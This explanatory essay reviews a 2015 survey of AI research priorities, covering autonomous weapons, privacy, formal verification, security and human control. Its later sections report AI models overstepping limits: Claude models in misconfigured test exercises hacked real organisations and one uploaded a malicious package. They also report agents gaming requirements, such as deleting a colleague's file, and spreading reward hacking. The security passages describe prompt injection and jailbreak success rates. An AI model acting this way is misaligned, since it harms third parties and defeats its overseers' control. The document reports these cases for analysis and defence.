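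Defining autonomy is just as difficult. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That includes defensive guns that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades, which few governments want to ban. A 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent", so a ban based on that definition would have prohibited nothing. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a drone may need only different software to choose its own targets.

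Supporters of a ban make several arguments. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Russell has emphasised that a small group can kill very large numbers of people if its weapons need no operators. Another argument is that opposing systems might start a battle by accident, too quickly for anyone to stop it.

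The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian case for regulated use of autonomous weapons. He argues that a machine can hold its fire when in doubt because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. His argument depends on weapons that can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or from someone trying to surrender. Progress in AI makes such weapons more plausible, but it doesn't address Russell's worry, since an accurate weapon is more useful to a tyrant than an inaccurate one. The argument for a ban based on scale therefore holds up better as AI improves.

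The article's wording on responsibility became stricter between draft and publication. In the January 2015 draft, Russell and colleagues asked how to fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the published article, they ask how responsibility can "remain associated with specific human actors". The change matters because distributing responsibility among a commander, an operator, a programmer and a manufacturer could leave each with too small a share to be punished.

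Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

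The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. Its 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They agreed to more talks and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Most states had arrived in favour of a binding agreement, The New Indian Express reports in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but they could not override those objections because decisions required consensus.

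### Privacy and surveillance

One question in the article is how AI's ability to interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy. Its references include *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2000), by Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant, which describes one technical approach in which each person adds a random number to a sensitive value before handing it over. The data collector never sees the true value but knows the distribution the random numbers came from.

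If 10,000 people report their ages after adding a random number between −30 and 30, a single report gives little information about that person's age. But the errors largely cancel out, so the average of the reports will typically be within about 0.2 years of the true average. To recover the whole age distribution, the collector starts by treating all ages as equally likely. For each report, it calculates how probable each true age is, given the noise and the current estimate. It averages these probabilities over everyone to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Agrawal and Srikant showed that a classifier trained on such reconstructed distributions could be nearly as accurate as one trained on the original data.

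The noise doesn't protect everyone equally. For example, anyone whose reported age is 125 must be at least 95. If people report the same value repeatedly with fresh noise, the collector can average the reports and find the true value. The method also can't stop a company from learning a general pattern and using it to guess something private about a person who never contributed any data. Most importantly for the article's question, noise in a database doesn't help when a system is meant to recognise a particular face in a crowd.

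Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time by their faces or other biometric features in public places. Police may still do so to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, but they generally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act leaves two large gaps. It is more lenient about searches of recorded footage, even though a government can learn much the same about a protester from a recording as from a live camera, and it doesn't apply to national security at all.

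### What computer scientists owe

On professional ethics, the article raises the question of what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. A later dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government shows how far computer scientists can press their views. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

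Professional responsibility supports Anthropic's position, since engineers know where their systems fail and the law may permit uses they consider dangerous. But elected officials, unlike a private supplier, answer to voters for military decisions. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the security argument. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation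 Upheld* (2026).

Professional codes offer little help with autonomous weapons. The article cites the Principles of Robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, but their rule against designing robots mainly to kill or harm people exempts national security.

### Judging a policy

Russell and colleagues suggest six criteria for judging a policy: whether anyone can verify compliance, whether it is enforceable, how far it reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling desirable technology, how easily governments can adopt it, and whether it can adapt to changing circumstances.

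Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does well on enforceability, because a company needs authorisation for its cars to drive themselves and the regulator can suspend or withdraw it. The Act is also adaptable, since ministers set out the detailed safety principles in a separate statement that they can revise without a new Act. It was relatively easy to adopt because Britain already had compulsory motor insurance. Its effect on innovation is mixed. Companies get clear rules, but American robotaxis had carried passengers for years before the British scheme was due to take full effect.

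The Act's effect on risk will remain unknown until many cars are operating under it, and verification is its weakest point. Its safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such drivers. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones, so a company could use the same method, beat the average and still fall short of the British standard.

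## Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science priorities in the 2015 article start with mathematical proof. Russell and colleagues give a verification theorem the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a driverless car's braking software, φ might be that the road is dry and the sensors work, and ψ that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. A proof covers every situation in which φ holds, including those nobody thought to test, but it guarantees nothing when φ is false, such as on an icy road.

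### From seL4 to whole systems

The article's main example of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that shares out a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart). Its developers wrote a formal specification of what each kernel operation should do and proved that the C code never does anything else. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about half a working day per line of code.

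In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel's proofs, completed a proof that the kernel stops programs on 64-bit Arm processors from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, this means that an attacker who takes over a car's music player can't use it to reach the brakes, provided that seL4 keeps the two apart and the proofs' assumptions hold, such as that the hardware behaves as modelled. The proofs don't cover timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

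Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could combine guarantees about components into guarantees about whole systems. This requires showing that each component guarantees what the next one assumes. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second. In daylight, its camera system reports every stationary obstacle by the time it is 50 metres away. The planning software orders full braking within half a second of a report, during which the car covers 10 metres. On a dry road the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs another 33 metres to stop (20² / (2 × 6)). The total is 43 metres, so in daylight on a dry road the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

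Engineers can prove the planner's guarantee and measure the brakes. The camera's guarantee is the hardest to establish because the camera system is a neural network that learned from examples. The article mentions the alternative of proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has. The car would then provably brake whenever the camera detects a pedestrian, but the proof would not cover pedestrians the camera misses.

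### Why learning systems are harder

Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so a guarantee for the camera has to be statistical. The article refers to "probably approximately correct" bounds, of which the simplest is:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of training examples, H is the set of functions the learning algorithm could produce, |H| is the number of functions in that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. The highest acceptable error rate is ε, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails because the examples were unrepresentative. If the algorithm finds a function in H that gets all m examples right, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most ε.

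A function with an error rate above ε gets all m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them gets every example right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

A network with a million 32-bit parameters can take 2^32,000,000 different settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With ε = 0.001, the bound requires about 22 billion independent examples. The choice of δ hardly matters, since setting it to 1% adds only about 4,600 examples. An error rate of 0.001 still isn't very safe, because a camera system that classified ten images a second could make a mistake every 100 seconds.

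The bound is very pessimistic, and real networks perform well after far fewer examples. Engineers can also get a guarantee from much less data by testing the finished network on new examples. This test considers only one function, so |H| is 1, ln|H| is 0, and about 4,600 examples without an error are enough. But the test, like the bound, assumes that the examples are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet, so a car that passes in Phoenix has no guarantee in snow, however many examples its makers used.

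Some researchers prove properties of the trained network itself. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The researchers could state this formally because the inputs were a handful of numbers, such as distance and angle. Even so, each network had 300 artificial neurons that could be on or off, giving up to 2^300 combinations to rule out.

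Later tools rule out most combinations at once by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take, and they work on much larger networks. They usually prove something narrow, for example that no sufficiently small change to a particular photograph will alter the network's label for it. This is much weaker than proving that the network recognises pedestrians. Proving that a large language model gives good answers is harder still, because there is no agreed formal definition of a good answer. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* raised the possibility that engineering standards would do more than formal verification to create confidence in large AI systems, which still looks right for the learned parts of such systems.

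### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs about ordinary software far easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit this work even though they make things up, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a project with the company Theorem. It started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into proofs that covered every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests in 123 open-source libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. In the terms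 of the 2015 article, the assumptions φ are the size limit and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and the requirement ψ is that the program exits normally, which doesn't guarantee that it returns the right answer.

A Google team has proved more ambitious properties of a single program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read, but people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties to be proved, on which the proof rests.

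Most of the human work in formal verification now lies in writing and checking specifications. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's engineers found it harder to produce definitions that people could check than to produce the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying so, but Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave users wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer of its code.

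These proofs all concern ordinary software, not the AI that wrote them. Claude's proof that a library cannot crash, for example, does not guarantee how Claude will behave on its next task. Verified software can still make AI safer by limiting what an AI system can access, which is what Russell and colleagues meant by building AI "on top of verified substrates".

### When the assumption is false

A verified system can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues add that the two problems can combine, when a system does damage by satisfying ψ in conditions where φ doesn't hold. Events in 2026 were a clear example of this.

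Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises where the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. In four incidents, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The assumption φ was that the model could reach only simulated machines, and the requirement ψ was that it should get the secret text. Breaking into machines would have been harmless if φ were true, but it was false, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and the package was installed on 15 systems.

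In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

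The Opus 4.7 incident is therefore almost purely a case of a false assumption, while Mythos 5 also had the wrong priorities, because it kept pursuing the task despite good reason to doubt the assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that isolating the test machines would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would not have corrected the models' behaviour. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

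### When the requirement is wrong

To illustrate a wrong requirement ψ, the article borrows an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If a room has 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once scores 50 grams. A robot that dumps and collects the same dirt 12 times in an hour scores 600 grams, so it satisfies the requirement better. The article proposes rewarding a clean floor instead of collected dirt, which removes the incentive to dump dirt. However, a robot could still meet the new requirement by throwing away a child's jigsaw.

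AI agents now do similar things in tests of office and programming work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion met the request for more space but violated the unstated requirement to leave colleagues' work alone.

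OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't predict how often the models cheat in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, because all the models had the same tasks and a badly worded requirement can't fully explain differences this large. Developers can evidently train a model to follow much of what a request leaves unstated, a possibility that the short-term half of the 2015 article doesn't discuss.

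Wording still affects whether agents cheat, as does the example set by others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that the experimenters would accept any work that passed the visible tests. The rate was 94% among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

No proof can establish that a requirement is the right one. Proving that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour would require a formal definition of "desirable", and someone would then have to ask whether that definition was right. To find out whether the owner wants a clean floor, for example, someone has to ask the owner. Proofs can show that two requirements conflict, or that one follows from another.

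### Security

Russell and colleagues discuss two security problems: bugs in ordinary software and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Their example of a bug is Heartbleed, which came to light in 2014. An attacker could send a web server a short message to repeat and overstate its length, and the server would send back the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, sometimes including passwords. Proofs of memory safety rule out this type of bug. During its verification project, Anthropic found bugs in widely used libraries that had gone undetected for years, which suggests that many more remain in software nobody has tried to verify.

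The article said attackers would probably use AI, and they now do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group the company believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. Defenders can use the same abilities to find holes first, but an attacker needs only one hole left open, so proofs that cover every input are especially valuable to defenders.

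The article's definition of security covers attacks that manipulate an AI system through its inputs, but the article does not discuss them. For instance, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page forwards its user's emails. The omission is surprising because Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it.

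Such manipulation is harder to prevent than Heartbleed. A conventional program can keep its instructions apart from the data it processes, but a language model takes in both as text, so there is no single faulty line to correct. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 230 attempts if each attempt were independent. It is therefore safer to assume that some attacks will work and to restrict what the model can do, for example by requiring approval before an assistant that reads web pages sends an email.

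### Control

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, which slows it down. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself and can intervene, but has to notice a problem in time. Russell and colleagues suggested using automated vehicles to study how control should pass between person and vehicle.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control from automation. They asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading a magazine, by which time the car had gone 190 metres. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, or 800 metres. Drivers might react faster in an emergency, but they may still drive poorly just after taking the wheel. In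 another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Robotaxi companies avoided the handover problem by removing the driver. Waymo's remote staff can give a car guidance, but the car does the driving and has to stop safely if it can't continue. This works only if the car doesn't need a person to take over within seconds, and the crash data suggest that Waymo's cars usually don't.

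Remote staff can't answer every request at once. This raises the article's other question about control, which is how to apply human judgement to the decisions where it is most useful. Suppose four stopped cars send requests for help and an operator has time for only two. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Chance the car errs alone | Cost of an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
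| Unclear pick-up point | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| Cones across the lane | 10% | $6,000 | $600 |
| Police officer's hand signals | 4% | $30,000 | $1,200 |
| Faulty lights at a level crossing | 0.02% | $1,500,000 | $300 |

If the operator never makes mistakes, the best choice is the police officer and the cones, which avoids an expected loss of $1,800. Choosing the cases where the car is most likely to be wrong would avoid $630, and choosing those where an error costs most would avoid $1,500.

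Operators also make mistakes, so the value of a review is (p − q) × c, where p is the car's chance of error, q is the operator's, and c is the harm an error causes. q tends to rise when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So as a machine improves, the person checking it may get worse at catching its remaining errors.

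The value of p is also uncertain, because it usually comes from the machine. A car that classifies a flooded road as merely wet, with high confidence, will not flag the decision for an operator. Operators can find such errors only by spending some of their time reviewing a random sample of the decisions that the machine did not flag.
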